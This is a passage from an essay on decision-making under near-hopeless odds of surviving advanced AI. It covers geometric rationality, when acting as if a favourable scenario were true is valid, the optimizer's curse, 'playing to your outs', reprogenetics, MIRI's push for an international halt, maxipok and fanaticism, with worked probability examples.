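A more ambitious defence of logarithms would apply even to a single bet. Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) gives that name to a group of methods that tend to maximise the geometric expectation of some natural feature of the world or the person. A geometric expectation raises each possible value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, whereas an ordinary expectation adds up the values weighted by their probabilities. For the earlier lottery between survival probabilities of 0.1% and 1%, the geometric expectation is 0.32%, compared with an ordinary expectation of 0.55%. Maximising a geometric expectation is the same as maximising an expected logarithm.

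The methods include Kelly betting, Nash bargaining and Thompson sampling. In Nash bargaining, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. In Thompson sampling, a person tries each option with the probability they assign to it being the best.

Garrabrant argues for Kelly betting on the grounds that it is fair to each of a person's own hypotheses. The bettor divides the money among the hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities and bets each share on what that hypothesis predicts. With $100 and the coin that has a 60% chance of heads, the bettor puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. Together these amount to a $20 bet on heads, which is the Kelly stake. This argument doesn't depend on what happens over a long run of bets.

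He also suspects that natural selection favoured this way of thinking, since Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money if the game lasts long enough. As evidence, he mentions that people are naturally averse to risk, though he had not examined the data in depth.

Near the end of the sequence, he gives four reasons why his community, many of whom worry about existential risk, has moved too far from geometric rationality. One is the belief that the world may end soon. If few rounds remain, there is no long run in which Kelly betting can outperform other strategies, and little time to use what Thompson sampling discovers. Cooperation is also harder to maintain when people don't expect to meet again. He replies that Kelly betting is reasonable even in a single round, and that people who have practised a strategy all their lives shouldn't abandon it just before the end.

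In the worked examples above, the best strategy does become bolder as the rounds run out, which supports the belief he is resisting. Fairness between hypotheses is a weak reason to ignore this when the aim is survival. In the earlier example with a 90% mainline and a 10% favourable scenario, dividing effort fairly would put 90% of it into the mainline, where it does almost nothing for overall survival.

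Another reason applies to people who care about something much larger than they can affect. A logarithm is almost a straight line over small changes, so a small donor who wants to maximise the logarithm of a large charitable fund should act much as if maximising the fund itself. Garrabrant replies that many donors reason alike, so their decisions aren't really small. A calculation supports this. If a thousand equal donors each stake everything on a separate toss of the 60% coin, the fund will almost certainly grow by about 20%, but if they all bet on the same toss, they have a 40% chance of losing everything. People who back long shots should therefore check whether other people's long shots would fail for the same reason as their own.

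Garrabrant also blames utility theory. Someone with a utility function never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its outcomes, but Nash bargaining often recommends a lottery as a fair compromise. People who accept utility theory therefore conclude that the compromise is a mistake. Garrabrant thinks utility functions are optional, because the usual arguments for them do not cover people who follow the plan they would have chosen before learning which situation they were in. Even if he is right, maximising expected log-odds would still sometimes mean choosing a lower chance of survival.

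His remaining reason is the belief that failure is almost certain. People who expect to lose want to take risks and assume they will be lucky, and ordinary expectations tend to favour risk more than geometric ones do. Garrabrant answers that if everything looks doomed, people should try not to make things worse. If their view is correct, they will probably lose whatever they do. Their best hope is that it is wrong, and then no one should want them to take drastic risks because of it.

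This is good advice, but it relies on expected utility. Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident in a view that puts the probability of survival at 0.001%, and thinks the probability would be 60% if that view were wrong. A desperate scheme would raise the 0.001% to 0.1% but lower the 60% to 50%. The overall probability of survival would fall from 6.0% to 5.1%, so anyone maximising expected utility would reject the scheme, even though it would raise expected log-odds by almost six bits.

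Garrabrant says he has no complete mathematical theory, only a reaction to one he considers flawed. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a restatement published in December 2025, develops the idea of a geometrically rational agent step by step and leaves many questions open.

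## Acting as if the favourable scenario were true

People who see almost no hope sometimes argue that humanity is lost unless a particular scheme works, so they may as well assume that it will. If they are wrong, they reason, everyone dies anyway, so the mistake makes no difference. An imaginary questioner in Yudkowsky's 2022 post makes this argument, claiming that all of humanity's expected utility lies in the worlds where the scheme is feasible. Yudkowsky rejects it. Weighting scenarios by their probability is usually safer than conditioning on one of them, but the two methods always agree under one condition.

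### When conditioning is valid

Let S be the assumption that the scheme depends on, and w the probability that S is true. If people choose action A instead of action B, the overall survival probability changes by

w × [p(A | S) − p(B | S)] + (1 − w) × [p(A | not S) − p(B | not S)].

Someone who conditions on S looks only at the first bracket. This always gives the right ranking if the second bracket is zero for every pair of actions, meaning that the choice of action makes no difference when S is false. The factor w then shrinks all the differences by the same proportion and can't reverse any. Savage made a similar idea one of his axioms, the sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same results whenever an event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does.

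The condition can hold even if survival is 40% likely where S is false, as long as no available action would change that probability. It doesn't hold in a nearly hopeless world that people could still make worse.

Suppose S has a probability of 2%, and a plan would add 30 percentage points to the chance of survival if S is true. That adds 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points, to the overall chance. If S is false, the chance of survival is 3% without the plan, and the plan would cut it by a quarter, perhaps by using up money and goodwill. That subtracts 0.98 × 0.75, or 0.735 points. The plan therefore lowers the overall chance of survival by 0.135 points, though someone who assumed S would expect a gain of 30 points.

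The plan breaks even when the odds of S equal the loss divided by the gain. Here those odds are 0.75/30, or 1 to 40, so the plan would be worth adopting if S were more than 2.4% likely. If it cut the 3% chance by only a hundredth, to 2.97%, it would be worth adopting whenever S was more than 0.1% likely, so the damage a long shot does in other scenarios can matter as much as its chance of working.

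The comparison should also include anything else people care about. A scheme that uses up their savings or makes them dishonest leaves them worse off when S is false, even if they would have died anyway.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's most basic objection is that acting as if a favourable scenario were true is not how humanity would survive. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because its understanding of the problem was wrong in some way that happened to help. No one can know in advance where that error will be, and it is unlikely to be the one that any one person's favourite scheme relies on. In his view, the survivors will be people who kept working on the problem as it appeared to them, and so had the resources and sanity to use the opening when it came.

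Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 3% chance that some opening appears, and a tenth of that is the chance of the one opening a particular scheme relies on. As things stand, people would have a 10% chance of using any opening that appeared. General preparation would raise this to 20% for every opening, which adds 0.3 percentage points to overall survival. Work on the scheme would raise it to 60% for that one opening and do nothing for the rest, which adds 0.15 points. Someone who assumed that the scheme's opening would appear would think the specialised work five times as valuable as general preparation, when it is half as valuable.

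Yudkowsky also warns that surprises usually make a hard task harder. People who misunderstand rocketry don't usually find that their rocket flies on half the fuel. But good surprises can still account for most of the remaining chance of survival. If survival is 1% likely, a surprise that divides the odds by eight lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, while one that multiplies the odds by eight raises it by about 6.5 points. Even if bad surprises are nine times as common as good ones, about 87% of the remaining chance of survival comes from cases where the surprise is good. Preparing for an unknown opening is therefore also a bet on an improbable favourable world. Yudkowsky objects to people deciding in advance which favourable world it will be.

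He also thinks that people who make one convenient assumption go on to make more. Each time they meet an unwelcome possibility, they say they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Five independent assumptions that are each 30% likely have only a 0.24% chance of all being true. If expected utility did justify staking everything on an improbable assumption, he writes, a person would get to make "exactly one of them, ever".

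Expected utility doesn't impose that limit. Two assumptions that are each 30% likely have a 9% chance of both being true, which is better than one assumption with a 1% chance. But each extra assumption reduces the harm that a plan can afford to do. A plan that adds 30 points if a single 30% assumption holds can cost nearly 13 points elsewhere and still break even. If it needs five such assumptions, it can cost only 0.07 points. A limit of one makes sense for people who don't keep count, and Yudkowsky says that most people who reason this way don't even notice when they are doing it. (The 0.24% would be too low if the assumptions tended to be true together, as several might be if AI progress turned out to be slow.)

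First impressions of untested schemes are also too hopeful. Yudkowsky says that in a complicated, untested field, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working has a 0% chance, and one that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance. He expects AI alignment to be especially unforgiving, because many forces, some of them intelligent, could break a plan, and no one can fully test it beforehand.

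These two examples are fairly consistent. If "certain" means 99.9%, reducing it to 50% subtracts ten bits, which divides the odds by about a thousand. Dividing the odds by the same factor turns 40% into 0.07%.

### The optimizer's curse

Even people who aren't prone to wishful thinking have a statistical reason to distrust the scheme that looks most promising. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who rank options by imperfect estimates and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average. An option can come first because it is good or because people have overestimated it, so the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high.

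*Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates of their value are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. With thirty options, it will average about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. So if thirty survival schemes are all worthless, and the standard error in judging each is one percentage point, the one that looks best will appear to raise the chance of survival by about two points on average. Considering more schemes increases this overestimate.

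The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is much better than the others. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original simulation results because of an error in the model, but this pattern remained.

Their remedy is Bayesian. People should start from what schemes of this kind usually achieve, then move towards their own estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. If the true gains and the errors are both normally distributed, the rule is

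adjusted gain = typical gain + r × (estimated gain − typical gain)

where r is the variance of the true gains divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose such schemes add nothing on average, their true gains have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of one point. Then r is about 0.04, so a scheme that seems to add two points should count as adding about 0.08.

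This supports Yudkowsky's advice to discount such schemes heavily, but not his figure of 0%. The size of the discount depends on how varied the schemes are and how well people can judge them. No one has good data on either for a catastrophe that has never happened. The discount also applies to ordinary work, but it is usually smaller because people have more experience of what that work achieves.

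### Harm, and whether log-odds matter

Yudkowsky's last objection is that desperate schemes usually do harm. Their inventors tend to dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, so nothing filters out the bad schemes. The schemes also take people and money away from work on the world as it appears to be, which leaves everyone less prepared for an unexpected opportunity. One reader of the post gave the example of starting a world war because it might create a 2% chance of aligning AI.

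Lying is a less extreme example. Someone might hide how bad things look so that the public stays calm and supporters keep giving money. Yudkowsky answers that if an opportunity later appeared, the liars would need other people's cooperation, and no one would have reason to believe them.

Expected utility can account for all of these objections without log-odds. Harm and lost preparation belong in the second bracket of the formula, which conditioning leaves out. Extra assumptions lower w, and excessive optimism leads people to overestimate both w and the gain if S is true. Yudkowsky presents the argument as what expected utility recommends after sensible adjustments, and "dignity" as a quicker way to reach the same answer.

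Averaging log-odds across worlds would lead to a stricter objection, which he doesn't make. In the example of the harmful plan, suppose the chance of survival starts at 3% whether or not S is true. The plan raises it to 33% if S is true, a gain of 4.0 bits, and lowers it to 2.25% if S is false, a loss of 0.43 bits. Someone maximising expected log-odds would reject the plan unless S was more than 9.6% likely, while someone maximising expected utility would reject it unless S was more than 2.4% likely. If S were 5% likely, the first person would turn down a plan that raised the overall chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points.

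Yudkowsky tells some readers to stop reasoning with expected utility because they leave out important consequences. His example is robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people count the money but not the damage to trust and to their own cause, then conclude that expected utility favours the robbery. He thinks they would do better to rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He isn't arguing for another scale, and these people would probably leave out the same harms if they counted in bits.

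### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish wrote *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* believing that he was recommending the same strategy as Yudkowsky under a better name. The phrase "play to your outs" comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage usually just loses more slowly. A good player works out which cards could still win the game, or which ones the opponent might fail to draw, and plans for one of those events even if it is unlikely.

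This is sound advice in a card game because the game meets the condition for assuming the favourable scenario. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two particular cards from the 40 left in their deck, which gives them a 5% chance. If they draw neither, they lose however they have played, and a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one, so they should play as if they will draw one of them.

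Ladish recognises that the real world is far more complicated, and says he isn't telling people to bet on one clever scheme. Playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He suggests searching for alignment methods that might work, finding exceptionally talented researchers, and looking for policies that would allow more time.

He also separates comfortable assumptions from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably have several parts that must all go right. He thinks it is legitimate to start working on one of them, even if the others are unlikely to be ready in time.

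Suppose survival requires four independent things to go right, each with a 20% chance, so that the overall chance is 0.16%. How well someone does one part matters only if the other three succeed. They can therefore assume that success when deciding how to do their part, but not when deciding whether the whole plan is worth their effort. Doubling their part's chance of success adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival if the other three are certain, but only 0.16 points if each has a 20% chance.

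The part must also be necessary for survival, not just for one person's preferred plan. If people could survive some other way, work on the preferred plan might interfere with that. A statement such as "AI progress will be slow" can be a comfortable assumption for someone who merely hopes it is true, or part of a plan for someone who is trying to slow progress down.

### What the critics answered

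Several readers of Ladish's reply thought the comparison with card games was misleading. *Magic* players know what is in their deck, but no one knows all the ways in which humanity might survive. One reader warned against assuming that an apparent out is real, or that the outs people can see are a large share of the total. Someone who plays to the outs they have thought of may ruin others without noticing. For example, buying time can look like an out, and reckless ways of doing it can seem rational to anyone who assumes there is no other hope. People seldom state that assumption, because they make it by not asking what else might work.

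Another reader concluded that people should not play to their outs until they are sure they know all of them, which in practice means hardly ever. If one of the outs is that the situation is less bad than it looks, ordinary good play is usually best. Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said he didn't know of any, though he was working on things that an out might require. He still expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people will have found an out and played to it.

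A third reader doubted that the advice would work for a large group. They imagined a hundred people without a shared leader, all playing to different outs and often working against each other. This can be a serious problem even if each plan is good on its own. Suppose ten groups each have a different favourable scenario with a 3% probability, and the chance of survival starts at 3% in every world. Each group's plan adds 30 percentage points to that chance in its own scenario and cuts it by a quarter everywhere else.

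| Groups that carry out their plans | Overall survival probability |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00% |
| One | 3.17% |
| Two | 3.07% |
| Ten | 0.86% |

One plan helps, but adding a second does more harm than good because it damages the scenario the first group is counting on. If all ten groups judge their plans separately, they lose more than two-thirds of the chance they started with.

The most worrying objection is that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few people who came to believe that dangerous measures were necessary could outweigh many who didn't. The reader who raised it, who had also warned about unknown outs, expected Ladish's post to influence most people for the better. Ladish called the concern legitimate but thought it mattered less than the shortage of good plans. He added that people drawn to rash, destructive schemes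 tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack still killed more than a dozen people, so poor execution is only limited protection.

### Reprogenetics and slow AI

Reprogenetics means using technology to influence the genes of future children, such as by selecting or editing them. Some people hope it could produce unusually intelligent adults who would find a way to make advanced AI safe. But a critic of *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* pointed out that an enhanced child born today wouldn't be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The strategy therefore seems to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match human thinking in general, is decades away.

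TsviBT (2026), in *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, concedes that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrived within 15 years. The case for it rests on the chance that AGI takes longer. Suppose AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each year and destroys humanity when it does, and that enhanced people would otherwise make the world safe in 50 years. Faster progress in reprogenetics might bring that forward to 40 years. This saves humanity only if AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50, which has a probability of

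(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

where h is the chance of AGI in any year when it hasn't arrived already. The FAQ gives the results for 5% and 10%. The other two rows extend the same calculation.

| Chance of AGI each year | Median arrival | Chance of no AGI for 40 years | Gain from being ready 10 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 45% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
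| 20% | 3 years | 0.013% | 0.012 points |

This calculation weights scenarios by their probability, because it counts the worlds where AGI comes early and gives them a gain of zero. The gain depends heavily on slow AI progress, and raising the annual chance of AGI from 5% to 20% divides it by more than 400. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely should expect a gain of about 2.6 points, nearly all of it from the 5% case.

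The gains are also upper limits, because they assume that a decade of acceleration is achievable, the technology works, and the people it produces succeed. If the technology had a 50% chance of working and its beneficiaries a 30% chance of succeeding, the 5.2 points would shrink to about 0.8. TsviBT also relies on an argument against being confident that AGI is near, namely that AI systems have acquired most of their abilities by imitating human work and still learn far less efficiently than people do. This argument is disputed, and the FAQ describes itself as a collection of arguments on one side.

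Reprogenetics comes fairly close to meeting the condition for acting as if the favourable scenario were true, since it does little for or against survival if AGI comes early. TsviBT also argues that each extra person or donation counts for more in reprogenetics because the field is so neglected. A newcomer might be the third person trying to speed up human intelligence amplification, compared with the 3,000th working on AI safety. But a donor who chose reprogenetics over AI safety would still give up whatever their money might have achieved if AGI came early.

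Reprogenetics could also do harm. The FAQ leaves out ways that more intelligent people might increase the danger from AI. One commenter warned that genes with small, separate effects might have unexpected side effects in combination, which would take decades to measure, and that earlier attempts to improve heredity had gone badly wrong. TsviBT replied that eugenics had let those in power decide which traits were good, while reprogenetics should leave the choice to parents. This doesn't settle the medical question, and both concerns apply however fast AI develops.

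### MIRI and an international halt

In 2022 Yudkowsky doubted that persuading AI companies to be careful would help much. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. In 2023 MIRI began to prioritise policy and communications over technical research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

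Its leaders gave two reasons. They had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and after ChatGPT's release the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan they knew of looked worse.

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said "the most viable path" was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It also asked for a less drastic measure, which it called an off-switch. Governments and AI companies would set up the legal procedures and controls on computing power needed to stop dangerous development if they later decided to.

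*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) developed the proposal into a draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks. That year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that makes the case to the general public. MIRI said that some members of the US Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but that world leaders were still far from coordinating a response.

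The campaign continued in 2026 with MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, which introduced a channel for AI news and analysis and reported that MIRI's governance researchers had published six new papers. MIRI has also compiled statements since 2017 in which the Chinese government and prominent figures in China expressed willingness to engage on global AI governance. This matters because a halt without China would probably fail, but willingness to discuss governance does not imply willingness to stop.

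MIRI's change of direction fits Yudkowsky's account of how people might survive. Public opinion shifted in a way MIRI's leaders hadn't expected, and they redirected their work to take advantage of it, without assuming they will succeed. An off-switch could also be useful if governments refuse to halt now but change their minds after a serious accident.

The campaign could still do harm if it fails. One reader of MIRI's announcement predicted that it would achieve little politically but discourage people from technical research. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a halt, and that survival is 50% likely with a halt and 3% likely without one. A campaign that raised the chance of a halt to 2.2% would add about 0.09 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. If it also discouraged enough research to lower the chance of survival without a halt from 3% to 2.9%, its net effect would be to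 make survival slightly less likely.

MIRI's leaders would reject the 3%, because they have little hope for technical research without a halt. If survival without a halt were only 0.1% likely, the same proportional damage to research would reduce the chance of survival by just 0.003 percentage points, and the campaign would clearly be worthwhile. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely survival is without a halt.

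A critic of the MIRI strategy had a more basic disagreement. The critic put the risk of human extinction from AI below 20%, whereas several people at MIRI, by the critic's account, put it at 80% or more. The critic also expected AI to be very good for people alive today, and complained that MIRI's arguments had produced few predictions that anyone could test before a catastrophe. For someone with these beliefs, a successful halt would do great harm by delaying benefits that would probably have arrived safely. MIRI agrees that never building such systems would be tragic, but wants people to wait until they know how to build them safely.

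A halt and reprogenetics can also be two parts of one plan. *New cause area* calls a pause the top priority but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". Yudkowsky and Soares have similarly proposed that humanity use the pause to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Under such a plan, people work to slow AI progress, and each part is worth more if the other succeeds. TsviBT notes that if there is only one long-term out, having it ready a year earlier is as valuable as making the pause last a year longer.

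Suppose there is a 2% chance of a long enough halt, and a 30% chance that enhanced people or some other way out would succeed during it. If survival requires both, its overall chance is 0.6%. One more bit on the halt would raise this to about 1.2%, while one more bit on the way out would raise it to about 0.9%. An equal gain in bits therefore helps more on the halt, but far more people already work on AI policy than on human enhancement. One person making a small contribution would do more good working on enhancement if they could add at least 1.4 times as many bits there.

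Readers of MIRI's announcement disagreed about when that work should start. One argued for starting now, because a pause might be short or fragile, and a field that already had trained researchers could use it much better. Another replied that human enhancement was decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away, so people should focus on the pause.

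## How much effort a small chance deserves

Someone choosing between an AI pause and human enhancement has already decided to work on survival rather than spend the time and money on other causes or on enjoying life. Expected utility and overall log-odds rank survival plans in the same order, but they can differ on whether any plan is worth the time and money.

### The price of a bit

One more bit raises the survival probability from p to 2p/(1 + p), which is a gain of

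p(1 − p) / (1 + p).

When the probability of survival, p, is small, one more bit of log-odds raises it by about p, so a bit is worth about p times the value of survival. In a hypothetical example, survival is worth 1,000,000 units of other goods, and gaining each bit requires giving up 100 of those units.

| Survival probability | Value of one more bit (units) | Worth 100 units? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | No |
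| 0.01% | 100 | Break-even |
| 0.1% | 998 | Yes |
| 1% | 9,802 | Yes |
| 50% | 166,667 | Yes |
| 99% | 4,975 | Yes |
| 99.99% | 50 | No |

Someone maximising expected utility would buy the bit only if p was between about 0.01% and about 99.98%. Someone who valued every bit at the same amount, above 100 units, would buy at any p. They would give up 100 units to raise the chance of survival from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, although that gain is worth only a millionth of a unit.

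A bit that isn't worth buying alone may be worth buying with others. If p is 0.001%, the first bit is worth 10 units, and each later bit is worth twice as much as the one before. Five bits cost 500 units and are worth about 310 in total, while six cost 600 and are worth about 630, so buying bits is worthwhile only if you buy at least six.

A losing card player faces the same kind of choice. If the player values a win at $100 and the time and energy saved by resigning at $1, they should resign once their chance of winning falls below 1%. A better line of play that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.4% adds two bits of log-odds, but playing on is still worth only 40 cents. A player who assumed that a card they needed would come up would value playing on at the full $100.

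Yudkowsky seems to have set his own effort by expected utility. He worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, partly burned himself out, and says he never meant to keep that up forever. By 2022 he was taking some time off. In the table, a bit is worth 167 times as much at 50% as at 0.1%, so it made sense to give up more for it in the earlier years. If he had valued a bit the same at any probability, he would have had no reason to slow down.

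### When the stakes are vast

The break-even point depends on how much survival is worth. If it were worth a trillion units instead of a million, giving up 100 units to gain a bit would be worthwhile whenever p was above one in ten billion. Even if only the eight billion or so people now alive mattered, raising their chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million would save 8,000 lives on average.

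In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one reader suggested that it would be more dignified to enjoy the remaining time than to continue with something truly futile. A defender of the post replied that giving up might make sense if the future were worth ten or even a thousand times as much as the next few decades of one's own life, but that it is worth far more. Another reader did not value the future so highly. They would not accept a year of torture for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future, and would save their own child before an intergalactic network of civilisations. They thought they might have given up alignment research if they shared Yudkowsky's apparent estimate of p. This reader and the defender could agree on p and still disagree about whether to carry on, because they value survival so differently.

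Nick Bostrom takes the first view for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, quotes Bostrom's maxipok rule, "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning that intelligent life from Earth neither dies out early nor permanently loses most of what it could have achieved.

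Bostrom supports the rule with some very large numbers, which Tarsney (2023) quotes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. A future civilisation spread among the stars could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form, an estimate Bostrom gives only a 1% chance of being right. He then says that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply to 10³⁰, so his conclusion is too low by a factor of ten billion, an error that would be hard to notice by intuition.

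Maxipok ranks actions by p alone, so it gives the same ranking as overall log-odds and ignores differences in value among OK outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were dichotomous in value, but that people can also influence the long-term future in other ways. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control, making all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If survival without the lock-in is worth 1, the government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Maxipok still favours it because p rises from 0.99 to 1, which is an infinite gain in log-odds.

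For a pessimist, the same 5% loss would be well worth accepting. If the government raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected value of the future would rise from 0.001 to 0.0019, even after the loss. Maxipok is therefore a better guide when survival is unlikely, if people can still change that chance by a large factor. One reader defended maxipok by arguing that Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, which people should judge by how often it gives good answers compared with other simple rules.

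### One life or a thousand

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a less extreme kind of long shot in *On expected utility, part 2*. He compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives on average, but 99 times out of 100 it saves no one. He gives three arguments for taking the gamble.

The first breaks the small chance into larger ones. Suppose someone is indifferent between saving any given number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or none. They would then give up saving one person for certain in exchange for a coin toss that could save two. If they won, they would exchange those two for a toss that could save four. Seven tosses give them a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so they should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

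The second argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. The gamble saves all 1,000 people if ball 1 is drawn. Saving Bob, one of the 1,000, if ball 2 is drawn instead would be just as good, because the two balls are equally likely. By moving people one at a time, we can assign ten to each ball without changing the gamble's value. That saves ten people for certain, which is clearly better than saving one.

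In the third case, 1,000 people are drowning. Saving one at random gives each person a 0.1% chance of living, and the gamble gives each a 1% chance, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble.

The last argument applies most easily to a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because a plan that raises the overall chance of survival by one percentage point raises each person's chance by the same amount. The urn argument applies less well because it relies on moving people between balls, which is impossible if they all live or die together.

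One reader's instinct was still to save the one person. The reader wrote that in a real emergency, the rescuer would have a clear reason to think they could save one life but might be badly wrong about the 1%. The gamble is better only if its true chance of success is above 0.1%, so it loses its advantage if the 1% estimate is ten times too high. Carlsmith also warns that real cases are seldom this simple, and that accepting a likely failure is no excuse to stop trying to make it less likely.

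### The charge of fanaticism

The coin-toss argument can continue past seven tosses. Someone who accepted 173 tosses would have given up the certainty of saving one person for a chance of about 1 in 10⁵² of saving 10⁵² people. Carlsmith acknowledges that this follows if an outcome's utility has no upper limit.

Philosophers call the resulting view fanaticism. Roughly, it holds that it is right to give up any sure good, however great, for any chance, however small, of a good that is large enough. One of Tarsney's examples is giving up a guaranteed excellent future for all sentient life on Earth for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better one, with immediate annihilation if the gamble fails. Most people would refuse, however good the better future was.

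An older puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, is also a reason to limit utility. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units of utility if that is the first toss, 4 if it is the second, 8 if it is the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The player should then prefer the game to any prize it can pay. Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that natural extensions of the usual axioms to gambles with infinitely many outcomes rule out such preferences, and so require utility to be bounded above and below.

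Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. Tarsney points out that real choices are rarely between a tiny probability and a certainty. A voter usually adds slightly to a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, and someone working on existential risk is often in a similar position. Anyone who fully rejects fanaticism would have to hold that some sure improvement is better than any sufficiently small shift in probability, however much is at stake and wherever the probability starts.

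A person who always prefers one sure unit to a 1 in 1,000 chance of any larger gain has circular preferences. For example, a lottery might have 1,000 equally likely tickets, each worth 1,001 units. Each trade adds one unit to every ticket and takes 1,001 units from one ticket, a different one each time. The person will accept every trade. After 1,000 trades, each ticket has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so the person is certain to be one unit worse off than at the start.

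A different threshold changes only the number of trades. If the person ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, completing the circle may take 10¹⁵ trades, so no one is likely to exploit it. Tarsney still considers circular preferences a very serious problem. He doesn't conclude that everyone must be a fanatic, since the positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism relies on more contentious assumptions. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should accept that they may have no settled preference between some sure goods and some long shots.

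### Limits, thresholds and corrected estimates

Bounded utility stops people from giving up an excellent guaranteed outcome for a tiny chance of a better one, but they can still give up guaranteed benefits for tiny changes in the probability p. It also restrains optimists less than pessimists.

Suppose the utility of a world with N happy lives is N/(N + 10¹²), which never exceeds 1, and that a catastrophe leaves almost no lives while survival leads to 10⁵⁰. Adding one happy life for certain then matters almost entirely in the worlds with a catastrophe, because one more life adds practically nothing to the utility of 10⁵⁰. A person who puts the chance of survival at 0.1% should prefer the certain life to any plan that adds less than about one in a trillion to that chance. A person who puts it at 99.9% should choose the plan even if it adds only a little over one in a quadrillion. If utility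 were proportional to the number of lives, both would choose any plan that added more than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

Mogensen considers a bounded utility function that is also a logistic, S-shaped curve, but relates utility to the total value of the world rather than survival probability to effort. A person with this utility function is averse to risk on the upper half of the curve and seeks it on the lower half. Their willingness to gamble on humanity's survival could then depend on how much happiness or suffering they think there is on distant planets.

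Another remedy is to ignore tiny probabilities, an idea that goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The simplest version ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. This fails because describing outcomes in enough detail could put all of them below the threshold. More careful versions ignore only the tails, meaning the very best and worst outcomes up to a small total probability. As Tarsney notes, the philosopher Petra Kosonen and others have found that these versions can still be fanatical, because they give full weight to small shifts in the middle of the range.

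Suppose the threshold is one in a million. Someone who puts the chance of survival at one in a billion would ignore it and see no value in doubling it. But a person who puts it at 30% would give full weight to a plan that raised it by one in a billion. Ignoring the tails therefore gives extreme pessimists a reason to give up, but it doesn't limit how much anyone else should sacrifice for a tiny improvement.

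People might also reject long shots because they don't trust their own estimates. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues a story by Bostrom in which a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in ten quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 days on average. He values his wallet at one day, so he hands it over. In Russell's sequel, a friend asks what Pascal should do next time if he might misjudge the probability.

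Suppose Pascal is as likely to overestimate a probability by a factor of ten as to underestimate it by the same factor. His errors cancel out in log-odds, but his average probability estimate is too high. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴, for example, is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost four times the middle value. Someone who estimates tiny survival probabilities in bits, a unit of log-odds, could likewise overstate how much a long shot is worth, even if their estimates in bits are right on average.

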